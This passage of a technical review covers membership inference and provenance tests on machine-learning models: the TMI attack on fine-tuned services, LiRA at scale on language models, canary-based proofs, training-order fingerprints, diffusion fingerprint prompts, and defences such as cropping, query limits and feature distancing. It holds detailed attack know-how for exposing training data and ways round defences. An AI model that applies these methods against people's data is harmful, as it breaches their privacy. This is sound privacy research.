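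Sixty-four models of each kind are too few to fit a normal curve in many dimensions well to all the scores, because describing how 100 scores vary together takes 5,050 variances and covariances. Abascal and colleagues instead object that the scores add up to 1, so each one depends on the others, and the investigator would have to drop one arbitrarily. That objection seems weak, because the remaining scores determine the dropped one.

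Ignoring the other labels doesn't fully explain LiRA's poor results, however. In one test, Abascal and colleagues gave TMI only the top label and its score, and divided the remaining confidence equally among the other labels. The AUC fell only from 0.777 to 0.764, still far above the 0.593 of the adapted LiRA on the same task. Much of TMI's advantage there must come from how the metaclassifier uses the top label and its score. (Oddly, giving it the top five scores lowered the AUC to 0.709.)

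### Results by task

Abascal and colleagues pretrained the smaller models on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned them for three tasks. The task most similar to pretraining, coarse CIFAR-100, uses new photographs from the same 100 classes but sorts them into 20 broader ones. The second is CIFAR-10, and the third is identifying 37 breeds of cats and dogs. They pretrained the larger models on Tiny ImageNet and fine-tuned them on Caltech 101.

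| Fine-tuning task | Share of weights updated | AUC | TPR at 0.1% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse CIFAR-100 | Last layer only | 0.777 | 5.7% | 16.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Last layer only | 0.684 | 2.0% | 8.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 62% | 0.641 | 1.1% | 5.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 0.624 | 1.1% | 4.7% |
| Pet breeds | All | 0.552 | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| Caltech 101 | Last layer only | 0.914 | 20.7% | 41.5% |
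| Caltech 101 | 34% | 0.855 | 11.0% | 26.5% |
| Caltech 101 | 96% | 0.823 | 7.7% | 20.6% |
| None: LiRA on the CIFAR-100 model itself | – | 0.832 | 15.6% | 22.9% |
| None: LiRA on the Tiny ImageNet model itself | – | 0.975 | 37.2% | 60.1% |

The results for the CIFAR-100 models' three tasks follow the order that the averaging problem predicts, with the most similar task revealing the most about the pretraining data. This only weakly supports the theory, because the tasks also differ in other ways. Coarse CIFAR-100 provides 20 scores to learn from, while CIFAR-10 provides ten. The pet classifiers were the only ones with every layer fine-tuned, because they were nearly useless with frozen layers. Every CIFAR-100 photograph also belongs to one of the 20 coarse classes, so the coarse CIFAR-100 test, the most successful of the three, was the one where the target had a suitable label.

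Updating more of the weights weakened the attack but didn't stop it. On Caltech 101, it still found 7.7% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1% after the operator had updated 96% of the weights. On CIFAR-10, with 90% of the weights updated, the attack was right 58.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Abascal and colleagues conclude that they can still infer the status of "the majority of samples", which makes the attack sound stronger than it was on CIFAR-10.

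### Language models

Abascal and colleagues could not afford to pretrain language models, so they downloaded Transformer-XL, a model with 283 million weights that had been trained on a public collection of Wikipedia text with known training and test portions. They fine-tuned the last third of the weights to sort texts by topic. With 64 shadow models, the attack had an AUC of 0.673 when the fine-tuning texts came from DBpedia, which draws on Wikipedia, and 0.593 when they were questions from Yahoo Answers. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it found 3.4% of members with DBpedia and 2.6% with Yahoo Answers.

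These results are less convincing than the ones for images. All the shadow models came from the same pretrained model, so a passage was in the pretraining data of either all of them or none. Abascal and colleagues therefore couldn't compare IN and OUT models for a single passage. Instead, they trained one metaclassifier on the scores for all the tested passages, and they don't mention holding any passages out.

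If the experiment held out no passages, the metaclassifier could have retrieved stored answers that a real investigator wouldn't have. It was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which takes a vote among the stored examples most similar to the input. The examples most similar to the target's scores for a passage would often be the shadow models' scores for that same passage, stored with the correct answer. On DBpedia, the method worked best when the number of votes equalled the number of shadow models, as one would expect if the classifier was retrieving those answers.

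The experiment also covers a case where the attack is hardly needed, because anyone who can download the pretrained model can query it directly.

### How much the pretrained model itself would help

On coarse CIFAR-100, TMI had an AUC of 0.78, and LiRA had 0.83 when it queried the pretrained model directly. Identifying and obtaining the pretrained model helps more than this small difference suggests. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, direct access raised the share of members found from 5.7% to 15.6%. If 1% of the tested records are members, precision rises from 37% to 61%, which could decide whether a claimant has a case worth pursuing.

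Direct access to the pretrained model helps more when fine-tuning has hidden more information about the pretraining data. It raises the share of pretraining examples found from 2.0% to 15.6% for CIFAR-10 with frozen layers and from 0.5% to 15.6% for the pet classifiers, but nearly doubles the share for Caltech 101 with frozen layers. Abascal and colleagues treat the results from direct access as an upper bound, though a stronger attack than LiRA could presumably exceed them.

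An investigator who suspects that a service is built on a public model should therefore try to identify that model before testing for membership. They can then download it and test it directly, without imitating the operator's data or recipe. If the developer has published the training data, they can search it and may not need a membership test. An operator that holds the pretrained model's weights can already test it directly. For this reason, *A Comprehensive Analysis of Information Leakage in Deep Transfer Learning* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2020) treats the party that fine-tunes a model as the potential attacker.

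Identification helps much less when the pretrained model is private. It may reveal the architecture, which helps the investigator build better shadow models, but the investigator still has to query the model through the service. Even direct access would not remove the need for shadow models. LiRA also requires the pretrained model's original output layer, which an encoder sold for its features may not have.

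### Private fine-tuning doesn't protect the pretraining data

Some operators fine-tune with DP-SGD, a training method that limits each record's influence on the weights and adds random noise. DP-SGD gives the operator's records a differential privacy guarantee, but the guarantee does not cover the developer's pretraining data.

Abascal and colleagues froze the CIFAR-100 models and trained only the last layer with DP-SGD, at a strict setting of ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001. On coarse CIFAR-100, TMI's AUC fell from 0.777 to 0.722, and the share of members found at a false positive rate of 0.1% fell from 5.7% to 3.3%. On CIFAR-10, the AUC fell from 0.684 to 0.662, but the share found rose slightly, from 2.0% to 2.1%. Abascal and colleagues attribute the small drops to the noise making the classifiers less accurate. The pretrained layers are the same with or without DP-SGD, so there is little reason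 to expect a larger effect. Protecting the pretraining records would require privacy measures during pretraining.

People whose records are in both datasets may be misled by the guarantee. Abascal and colleagues put about 1,000 records in both the pretraining and the fine-tuning data and repeated the attack:

| Setting | Members found at 0.1% FPR | Limit if the guarantee covered all training |
|---|---|---|
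| ε = 0.5 | 2.5% | 0.16% |
| ε = 1 | 4.2% | 0.27% |

The limits come from the formula e^ε × FPR + δ. The attack can exceed them by a factor of more than 15 without contradicting the mathematics, because the guarantee only compares fine-tuning with and without the record, starting from the same pretrained model. It doesn't cover what that model had already learned from the record. An operator can't support the claim that its customers' data is private at ε = 0.5 unless it knows what was in the pretraining data.

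Pretraining may also affect how much private fine-tuning reveals about records that were never in the pretraining data. In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Pythia 1B, a language model with public pretraining data, on six datasets. At ε = 8, their strongest attack on the fine-tuning records had an average AUC of 0.78 for text similar to the pretraining data and 0.73 for text unlike it. Actual overlap made almost no difference, with an AUC of 0.76 for text from the pretraining set and 0.77 for unused text from the same source.

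The pattern did not hold when Marek and colleagues trained only the last layer. Unfamiliar text was then more exposed, with an AUC of 0.87 against 0.70. Some of their figures also look too high. At ε = 0.1, a test whose only information about membership comes from the target can have an AUC of at most about e^0.1 / (1 + e^0.1), or 0.52, yet several of the reported values are between 0.7 and 0.8. Something besides the target must have contributed, perhaps the reference model, which was trained on a different part of the same dataset.

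### Attacks on the operator's own data

An operator's fine-tuning records are usually much easier to detect than pretraining records. In *Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning in the Wild*, Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2020) pretrained a ResNet20 on Caltech 101, fine-tuned all its layers on each of three other image datasets, and attacked the fine-tuned models with a single shadow model.

| Data under test | Model queried | AUC |
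|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Pretrained model | 0.906 |
| Fine-tuning data | Fine-tuned models | 0.954, 0.994 and 0.998 |
| Pretraining data | Fine-tuned models | 0.522, 0.528 and 0.495 |

The attack on the fine-tuning data hardly depended on the shadow model having the same architecture as the target. With a VGG16 shadow model and a ResNet20 target, the AUCs were still between 0.947 and 0.977.

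The last row of the table describes an early attempt to answer the question TMI addresses. Zou and colleagues concluded from it that a fine-tuned model does not leak its pretraining data. Abascal and colleagues cite this work only for attacks on fine-tuning data and describe their own threat model as the first of its kind.

The two sets of results are closer than the conclusions suggest. Zou and colleagues fine-tuned every layer, and TMI had an AUC of only 0.552 on the pet classifiers, which were also fine-tuned in every layer. Frozen layers probably contributed a good deal to TMI's better results elsewhere, as did its 128 shadow models and separate metaclassifiers. AUC also doesn't show the whole leak. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, TMI found members on the pet classifiers at five times the rate of guessing, and Zou and colleagues did not measure their attack at such low rates.

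Zou and colleagues found that attacks on the fine-tuning data grew weaker as the operator froze more layers, since fewer weights could store anything about those records, but Abascal and colleagues found that attacks on the pretraining data grew stronger. So an operator who freezes layers to protect its own customers may put the people in someone else's pretraining data at greater risk.

Results for models trained from scratch may not carry over to either case. *Empirical Comparison of Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning* (2025) reports that LiRA behaves differently on a network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 than on the same network pretrained on ImageNet with only its last layer fine-tuned on CIFAR-10.

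The strength of attacks on fine-tuning data also creates a problem for anyone using TMI to accuse a developer of pretraining on a disputed record. If the operator fine-tuned on that record, the service's scores for it would probably change, and a metaclassifier trained only to recognise pretraining might wrongly indicate that the developer had used it. Abascal and colleagues don't test for this. An investigator could add shadow models trained on the record only during fine-tuning and check whether the metaclassifier can distinguish them from models pretrained on it.

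### What the attack needs

Abascal and colleagues acknowledge that TMI requires more than most membership tests. The investigator needs data similar to both the developer's and the operator's, and needs to know the architecture and how both parties trained, including which layers the operator froze. The service also has to return at least one numerical score, since the attack may not work on labels alone.

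The experiments met these conditions almost perfectly. The target was one of the 129 models, trained with the same recipe as the shadow models and on records from the same pool. Sharing a pool probably inflates TMI's success rates, as it does LiRA's. Abascal and colleagues did not measure how quickly the attack degrades when the shadow models' recipe differs from the target's.

The pretraining runs are the largest obstacle. A university group can pretrain 129 small image models, but the same group could not pretrain even one language model of 283 million weights. Only a few companies could afford to pretrain a current large language model once, and none would do it 128 times to settle a claim about one record.

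A later method, from *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning* (Abascal, Berrios and colleagues, 2025), avoids shadow models by testing whether a pretrained encoder's training data included a task, meaning a group of related records such as one person's photographs. The investigator sends the encoder several photographs of the person and measures how closely the resulting features are related, because encoders tend to produce more closely related features for photographs from a task they trained on. This works even with new photographs of the person, though having the training photographs gives a sizeable advantage. The method needs the encoder's features, so it suits cases where a company sells access to its encoder. It can't show whether any particular photograph was in the training set.

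## Membership tests on language models and what they show about descent

Few research groups could afford to pretrain even one large language model, let alone the dozens of shadow models that LiRA needs. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) identifies this retraining as the main obstacle to routine audits with shadow models.

Each record also leaves a fainter trace in a language model. An image classifier usually trains on each photograph many times, while a large language model often trains on each document once. In a 50-billion-token stage near the end of training for OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), each weight update uses about 2.1 million tokens. A 1,000-token document therefore supplies about one two-thousandth of one update, out of nearly 24,000 in that stage alone. Later updates overwrite part of the document's effect.

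### Thousands of reference models

When a membership test that uses little compute fails on a language model, either the test is poor or the model gives little sign of which texts it was trained on. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tried to determine which by running LiRA at full strength. They pretrained more than 4,000 language models, with 10 million to 1 billion weights each, on web text datasets of up to 50 million passages. Each attack used 128 shadow models, because doubling that number improved the AUC by only 0.2%.

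The table shows results for models that saw each passage once and trained on about 20 tokens per weight, the amount a standard rule recommends.

| Weights in the model | AUC of LiRA |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

Membership is therefore detectable, but only weakly. The figures may overstate LiRA's success, because each training set was a random half of a fixed pool, which tends to favor the attack. Hayes and colleagues had expected roughly the same result at every model size and can't fully explain why the results rose and fell. When they instead trained every model on the same 8.3 million passages, larger models were consistently more vulnerable to the attack.

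Repeating the training data raised the attack's AUC. Against a model with 44 million weights, the AUC was 0.620 after one pass over the data and 0.744 after two passes over half as much. Against a model with 140 million weights, it rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. The 0.573 is lower than the figure in the table, probably because the learning rate followed a different schedule. At very low false positive rates, however, the attack sometimes found fewer members after the extra passes, so the higher AUC did not make an accusation safer.

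LiRA's results for individual passages were also unreliable. For many passages, its chance of identifying a member was close to 50%, and a different random seed could reverse the result. Of the 1,000 passages with the highest scores for one model, 287 were not in its training data.

None of the 713 real members in that group was easy to extract from the model. For the easiest one, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of making the model produce the next 50 tokens. A positive membership test is therefore poor evidence that a model will reproduce the text.

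### An official training run, repeated with a few documents changed

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, tested a model with a much more realistic training history. OLMo 2 1B had already trained on 4 trillion tokens before the stage they studied. AI2 had published the model from the start of that stage, the order of the data and the finished model. Banaei and colleagues reran the stage in the same order but replaced 0.2% of the chunks with their own documents. They used AI2's finished model for comparison because its training was nearly identical but did not include those documents.

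They chose the documents in 7,814 pairs, matched for source, length and how predictable the model found them. A coin flip decided which document of each pair went in. For a document d, let L(d) be the average log-probability that a model gives its tokens. Its gain is

τ(d) = L_retrained(d) − L_twin(d),

and the effect of membership is the inserted document's gain minus its partner's.

The main results cover 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model, with one document in each pair inserted into the training data once. The average effect was 0.0221, so the model gave each token about 2.2% more probability. The inserted document had the higher gain in 85.4% of pairs, but the effect varied between pairs with a standard deviation of 0.0309, which is larger than the average. A test on single documents had an AUC of 0.767 and found only 3.8% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. If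 one document in 500 were a member, more than 99% of the documents flagged at that rate would be non-members.

Evidence accumulates much faster over a collection. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% level, an investigator needs about

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) / d)²

pairs, where d is the average effect divided by its standard deviation. With d = 0.71, that is 12.3, or 13 pairs in practice. No outsider has an exact twin, so Banaei and colleagues also tried models that an investigator might really have.

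| Model used for comparison | AUC for one document | Matched pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| None (best of several scores) | 0.566 | – |
| The published model from before the stage | 0.603 | 87 |
| AI2's run with the same data in another order | 0.745 | 14 |
| The exact twin | 0.767 | 13 |

One retrained model worked nearly as well as the twin. An investigator who can rebuild the developer's data and recipe may therefore need only one shadow model to test a collection for membership, where LiRA would use 128. Rebuilding the data is a demanding condition, since AI2's other run used exactly the same mixture.

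The choice of texts to compare the papers with matters as much as the choice of comparison model. ArXiv papers that Banaei and colleagues never inserted still gained 0.0421 on average, because the model had trained on other arXiv papers. Membership itself added only 0.0232 for arXiv papers. Someone who compared their physics papers with ordinary web pages could therefore find strong but misleading evidence that the model had trained on papers it had never seen, and adding more papers would not remove the error.

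Setting a separate threshold for each kind of text helped the test detect short posts. At a false positive rate of 1%, it found 52% of inserted posts from StackExchange, a family of question-and-answer sites, but only 5.5% of full arXiv papers. Detection also improved with repetition, from 6% of arXiv papers inserted once to 14% of those inserted twice, 41% of those inserted four times and 79% of those inserted eight times. The figures for repeated insertions are rough because each of those groups had only about 100 pairs.

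Documents inserted in the first 4,000 updates kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end of training, compared with 82% for those inserted after update 20,000. Yet early and late documents were about equally easy to detect at the end. The early ones had a larger effect at first because the learning rate was higher then, and this nearly offset their greater loss. AI2's later instruction training left 89% of the average effect in place.

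### Managing with few shadow models

Fine-tuned models are easier to audit because training a shadow model requires repeating only the fine-tuning. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (Rossi, Aerni and colleagues, 2025) used 64 shadow models and changed how LiRA uses their outputs.

The ordinary attack averages the losses on all the tokens in a passage, which discards the pattern among them. If a model has memorised a phrase, for instance, its losses on the words of that phrase may fall together. Rossi and colleagues keep the separate losses and model how they vary together. Because 64 models are too few to estimate all the variances and covariances directly, they blend the estimated table of them, S, with a much simpler one, F, which has equal variances and no correlations:

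Σ = (1 − α)·S + α·F.

The data determine α, which is larger when there are few models. Rossi and colleagues also use one table for both IN and OUT models, which doubles the number of examples the table is based on.

The improved attack found up to 87.5 times as many members as the ordinary attack at a false positive rate of 0.01%, when tested on conversations used to train a small network and to fine-tune Pythia 1B. The ordinary attack was close to guessing at that rate, so the improved attack may still have found only around 1% of the members. With fewer than 16 shadow models, averaging the losses worked slightly better, as long as the IN and OUT models shared one variance.

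An investigator who has the base model can compare the fine-tuned model with it instead of using shadow models. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes a test that compares the two models' probabilities where the fine-tuned model's top guess is wrong. The test runs each model once per passage, while some earlier attacks need about 42 or 101 runs. This comparison suits fine-tuning, where a model often sees each record several times. Banaei and colleagues found that the earlier model is a weak basis for comparison after a single exposure.

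### Diffusion language models

Most language models write one token after another, while a masked diffusion model learns to fill in randomly hidden tokens. *Membership Inference Attacks on Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (Shailesh K, May 2026) tested whether shadow models work on this newer kind of model.

The attack hides 5%, 20%, 35% or 50% of a passage's tokens, choosing them at random eight times at each level, and measures the model's loss in restoring them. A model trained on the passage should restore them more easily. A classifier then predicts membership from 46 numbers, which include these losses and other measurements. The targets were copies of a model with 0.6 billion weights, each fine-tuned for five passes over 1,000 texts of one type, such as Wikipedia articles or computer code.

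One detector was trained on texts labeled as members or non-members of the target's training data, labels that a real investigator would not have. Another was trained using three shadow models. The table gives averages over six types of text.

| Detector | AUC | Members found at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the target's own labels | 0.878 | 27.4% |
| Trained on shadow models | 0.858 | 19.5% |
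| Trained on shadow models, losses and uncertainty only | 0.843 | 19.2% |
| SAMA, an earlier attack | 0.816 | 4.9% |

Shailesh K calls the shadow-model attack nearly as effective as the first, which is true by AUC, but it found over a quarter fewer members at the stricter setting. Results at that setting depend on about three of the 300 non-members for each type of text, so the percentages are imprecise.

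The investigator must know the architecture and the fine-tuning recipe, and must read the target's hidden values and attention patterns as well as its outputs. Using shadow models removes only the need for the target's labels. The version in the third row comes closer to an outside test because it needs only the target's probabilities for hidden tokens. Shailesh K writes that the shadow models trained on unrelated types of text, but according to the paper's description of the data, the pool included all six types. The experiment therefore can't show how well the detector transfers to an unfamiliar type of text.

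### A test that uses only generated text

Commercial chatbots often return no probabilities. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only the text a model generates. The model is given the first half of a document and asked to continue it 50 or 100 times. The test then measures coverage, the share of the real second half that appears in a continuation in unbroken runs of at least a set length. If the real second half has 100 words, and a continuation contains a run of 12 of them and another of eight, coverage is 20%, provided both runs meet the minimum length. A high score, such as a high maximum over all the continuations, suggests that the model trained on the document.

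The table shows the AUC on three collections. In the first two, the members are old texts and the non-members appeared after the model's training ended. The third uses old and new versions of the same Wikipedia articles.

| Model | Books, old and new | Wikipedia, old and new articles | Wikipedia, two versions of each article |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4 | – | 0.84 | 0.57 |
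| GPT-4o | – | 0.83 | 0.55 |

For GPT-4, most of the apparent success disappeared when the articles covered the same subjects. Some of that drop is expected because two versions of an article share many sentences. But in date-based collections, old and new articles also differ in topic, and a model can continue an article about a familiar event more accurately without having trained on that article. Hallinan and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They also conclude that the test works less well on newer models, which fits the last column but contradicts the middle one.

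The test did better on fine-tuning data. On TÜLU, a family of open models with known instruction data, coverage had an AUC of 0.72 to 0.85.

### The objection that no valid non-members exist

A claimant in court would have to show that the test has a low false positive rate, which is the chance that it would flag a document if the developer had trained the same model without that document. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that this is impossible for ordinary data and a commercial model. Measuring the rate would require training such models, and an outsider knows neither the full dataset nor the training recipe.

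Claimants usually estimate a membership test's false positive rate by running it on other documents that the model can't have seen, but this doesn't measure how often the test would flag the disputed document on models that never trained on it. Suppose that, by chance in training, half of the models that never trained on a disputed chapter still predict it well, while all of them predict 1,000 other unseen chapters poorly. A test that flags well-predicted chapters will have a measured false positive rate of zero on the 1,000 chapters and a true rate of 50% on the disputed one.

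The other chapters may also differ from the disputed one in date or subject. A novelist could try to avoid this by using unpublished drafts of the same book. But once a book is out, a model can learn its sentences from reviews and fan discussions. These don't quote the drafts, so a model would predict the published text better than the drafts even if it never trained on the book itself.

*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes how a model's owner can also contest a positive result by forging a training log that appears to show the same model was trained without the disputed record.

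Zhang and colleagues' argument is convincing for closed models. It is weaker when the developer has published its data and training recipe, because one can then train a model without the disputed documents, as Banaei and colleagues in effect did. Even for closed models, a claimant who acts before publication has a good reply to the argument.

The reply is to put something random into the text. A news site could add a random nine-digit number to each article. Later it measures the model's loss on the article with the real number and with the alternatives, and ranks them. If the model never encountered the number, every number was equally likely to be the real one. The chance that it lands among the k lowest losses is therefore

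FPR ≤ k / |X|,

where |X| is the number of possibilities. Among a billion numbers, a place in the lowest 1,000 has a chance of at most one in a million. Nobody would test them all, but beating 999 randomly chosen alternatives already limits the chance to one in 1,000. The calculation needs no knowledge of how the developer trained its model. (A positive result could still come from a copy of the article on another site.)

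Zhang and colleagues also accept as evidence watermarks that the owner adds before releasing the text, and long passages that the model reproduces word for word. None of this helps a novelist whose book was published years ago without a random mark if the model does not repeat its sentences.

### Using the training order to identify a model

Developers shuffle their training data into a random order. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses that order for the reverse task, testing whether a suspect model descends from a developer's model when the training data is known. A palimpsest is a manuscript written over older, partly erased text. Training similarly writes later documents over earlier ones, so a model usually retains the later ones slightly better.

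1. The developer takes a random sample of passages from its training data and notes when the model saw each one.
2. It obtains the suspect model's log-probability for each passage.
3. It subtracts the log-probability from an unrelated reference model, because some passages are easy for any model.
4. It ranks the passages by this difference and by training order, and computes the correlation ρ between the two rankings.
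5. It converts ρ into a p-value, using

   t = ρ · √((n − 2) / (1 − ρ²)),

   which follows a t-distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom if the suspect model is independent of the developer's training run.

Unlike the p-values of most fingerprints, this one doesn't depend on a sample of unrelated models. If the suspect model has no connection with the training run, the shuffle was equally likely to put the passages in any other order, so only chance can produce a correlation. This is true even if the suspect's owner trained on the same documents in a different order.

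The correlations are small, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but the developer can test many passages. With ρ = 0.01, 10,000 passages give t = 1 and a p-value of 0.16, which is weak evidence, while a million passages give t = 10 and a p-value of about 10⁻²³.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested published models derived from two open families, Pythia and OLMo.

| Suspect models | Tokens queried | p-values |
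|---|---|---|
| 29 fine-tuned from Pythia | 100,000 | At most 10⁻⁸ for 25 of them |
| 12 fine-tuned from OLMo models | 5 million | Below 10⁻⁴ for all, below 10⁻¹³ for nine |
| OLMo 7B after 544 billion more tokens | 64 million | Below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| OLMo 1.7 7B after 2,300 billion more tokens | 256 million | Below 10⁻⁴ |

The four Pythia exceptions were all of the smallest size tested, and the three with the weakest evidence had become much worse at predicting ordinary text. The last two rows are relevant to a case like Composer 2 because they show that the order was still detectable after very long further training, though on the same kind of data as before. The test also revealed a probable labelling error in a Pythia model that researchers often use. Its documentation describes training data without duplicates, but its answers followed the order of the version with duplicates (p = 10⁻⁶⁰).

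The method also works on services that return only text, because the developer can estimate the probabilities from the generated tokens. Even one query per estimate gave low p-values.

Text that someone else has already generated, such as the posts of a suspected bot, is much harder to test. One approach is to count how often eight-token phrases from the text occur in each part of the training data. For an unmodified Pythia model, the median p-value was 0.025 with 1.28 million tokens of text and 0.0003 with 19.2 million. Another approach is to retrain the last part of the model on reshuffled data and check whether the original model assigns the text a higher probability than the retrained ones do. With very small models, 320 tokens were enough for p-values below 0.001. For OLMo 2 7B, Kuditipudi and colleagues report a median of 0.0014 from 640 tokens, but they estimated the normal variation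 from only two retrained models. A t-test that allows for this would give about 0.12.

The main obstacle is that the test requires a record of the order of the training data. Moonshot could apply the test to Composer 2 if it kept this record for Kimi K2.5, but an outside auditor would need Moonshot to share it. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose the order of just one part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles. The test also requires later text to leave a stronger trace than earlier text. In the OLMo stage that Banaei and colleagues repeated, early and late documents left almost equally strong traces, so the order of that stage's data would probably be hard to detect.

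A tiny p-value also doesn't prove that anyone copied weights, because it only rules out independence from the training run. A model would also depend on that run if it was trained on text generated by the developer's model, or trained from scratch using the developer's published data order.

### Prompts that make an image generator repeat itself

An image generator normally produces a different picture each time it is given the same prompt. For a few prompts, often ones whose training pictures the model has memorised, it produces nearly the same picture every time. *Fingerprinting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collapsed Generation* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses these prompts to recognise a model and its derivatives. Unlike optimised fingerprint prompts, these prompts read like ordinary requests, so a service is less likely to filter them.

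A developer can find such prompts by looking at the training examples with the lowest loss, where they are much more common. It generates several pictures for each candidate prompt and keeps the four prompts with the most similar results. To test a service, it requests four pictures for each of them, or 16 in all, and averages the similarity between pictures from the same prompt. It then compares this average, s, with the scores of N = 50 ordinary prompts on its own model, which have mean μ and standard deviation σ:

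t = (s − μ) / (σ · √(1 + 1/N)).

Huang and colleagues took candidate prompts from public lists of prompts known to reproduce training pictures. A p-value below 10⁻⁴ counts as a match. The p-value for Stable Diffusion 1.4 was about 10⁻²⁰. For three models that they treat as fine-tuned versions of it, the p-values were about 10⁻²⁰ (Stable Diffusion 1.5), 5 × 10⁻²¹ (Realistic Vision) and 6.5 × 10⁻⁸ (Deliberate). Prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.4 did not match version 2.1, nor did prompts for version 2.1 match 1.4.

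These p-values are much less informative than those from the training order. They measure how likely an ordinary prompt is to produce such similar pictures on the developer's own model, whereas a claimant needs to know how likely an unrelated model is to produce them on these particular prompts. An unrelated model could easily do so if both developers had trained on a web collection containing hundreds of copies of the same film poster.

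Huang and colleagues checked for this on a small scale. They trained four image generators on the same CIFAR-10 photographs with different random seeds, repeating the same 500 photographs about ten times as often as the rest. Each generator's outputs were still most repetitive on its own fingerprint inputs, and the test told all four apart. That is encouraging, but the inputs were numbered photographs instead of written prompts. The test on prompts compared only two original models, too few to estimate how often it would point to the wrong developer.

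## Defences and what they cost

An operator can interfere with these tests by changing or blocking the query, making the model's features less similar to those of the pretrained model, restricting the output, or training so that each record has less effect on the model. Most of these defences protect either the identity of the pretrained model or the people in the training data, but not both.

### Changing or blocking the query

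Chen and colleagues tune their images pixel by pixel to match a photograph's features in one candidate model. A small distortion can spoil that match but leave an ordinary photograph recognisable. They tested this on 21 CIFAR-10 classifiers, made by combining each of seven pretrained models with three designs of new layers. The service randomly cropped every incoming image to 85% of its area, then enlarged the crop to the original size.

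Correct identifications fell from 21 to 13. The classifiers' average accuracy also fell, from 77.5% to 72.3%, so customers would see nearly a quarter more mistakes. That is a large loss of accuracy when the method still identifies 62% of the services, compared with 14% for guessing.

An attacker could probably recover some of the loss. Because the crop is random, they could send each image several times and take the most common label. They could also optimise the images under many different crops, so that the match holds under most of them. Chen and colleagues did not test either method.

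A service can also limit the number of queries. The table shows how many a limit would have to catch.

| Test | What it looks for | Queries to the service |
|---|---|---|
| OSLO | One record | 1 |
| AdaptPrint | Pretrained model | 6 |
| RAFP | Pretrained model | 10 |
| LiRA, as run by Jebreel and Sánchez | One record | 18 |
| ZeroPrint or SetPrint | Pretrained model | 200 |
| Fu and colleagues, six candidates | Encoder | 310 |
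| Chen and colleagues, seven candidates | Pretrained model | 1,400 |
| Older label-only membership tests | One record | About 6,000 |
| LLMPrint, from text alone | Pretrained model | 30,000 |

A limit of 1,000 queries per customer would block the tests in the last three rows as they stand. But Chen and colleagues identified all 126 of their main targets with 700 queries, half their budget. Paying customers would not accept a limit low enough to stop a test of six or ten queries, and an investigator can spread a larger test over several accounts.

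Fu and colleagues call for general defences against their attack. Monitoring by the company that sells the encoder seems a good place to start, because the company receives nearly all the queries.

Providers can also monitor the content of queries. Optimised images often look like noise, and LiRA sends many near-copies of one photograph, but text is harder to screen. Hu and colleagues tested one filter for prompts meant to hijack a model and another for improbable text. The filters let through 95% and 81% of LLMPrint's prompts for Llama 3 8B, respectively. Using only the prompts that got through, LLMPrint still detected at least 92% of the fine-tuned variants, compared with 94% before. A stricter filter would catch more of LLMPrint's prompts but also block more prompts from genuine customers.

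### Moving the features away from the original

Wang, Yao and colleagues, who proposed the early method based on equal scores, also proposed a defence that makes the service's features less like the pretrained model's. The operator retrains every layer and requires the new features to stay at least a set distance from the old ones. Chen and colleagues tested a simpler version, which trains the model to

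minimise: classification loss − λ · (distance between new and original features),

with λ = 0.000001. The minus sign rewards the model for moving its features away.

This was the more effective of the two defences. The table shows the number of correct identifications out of 21. Random guessing would average three. The table includes results for images made from shallower layers, which an attacker might try because retraining often changes those layers less.

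| Images made from | No defence | Random cropping | Features moved away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last block of layers | 21 | 13 | 7 |
| Second-last block | 20 | 11 | 5 |
| Third-last block | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Accuracy of the service | 77.5% | 72.3% | 79.1% |

Using shallower layers did not help the attacker in any column. Chen and colleagues suggest that optimising an image for several layers at once might work better, though it would take much more computation, and they leave this to future work.

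The defence appears to have raised accuracy compared with classifiers whose pretrained layers were frozen. But training every layer on the operator's own images often improves accuracy by itself, as Chen and colleagues point out. A comparison with classifiers fine-tuned in the ordinary way would be better, and would also show how much of the protection comes from the distance term, because ordinary fine-tuning weakens the fingerprint too.

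The main drawback is the retraining, which updates millions of weights instead of the few thousand in a new last layer. It is generally impossible with a rented encoder.

Retraining every layer may also leave the operator's own training records more exposed, since Zou and colleagues found such records easier to detect when fewer layers were frozen.

### Restricting the output

Chen and colleagues' method only checks whether two images get the same top label, so adding noise to the scores has no effect on it if the top label stays the same. For example, an operator might add noise that changes a service's scores from beagle 0.71, basset 0.22 and fox 0.07 to 0.52, 0.31 and 0.17, which leaves beagle as the top label. Returning the word "beagle" without any scores has no effect on the method either.

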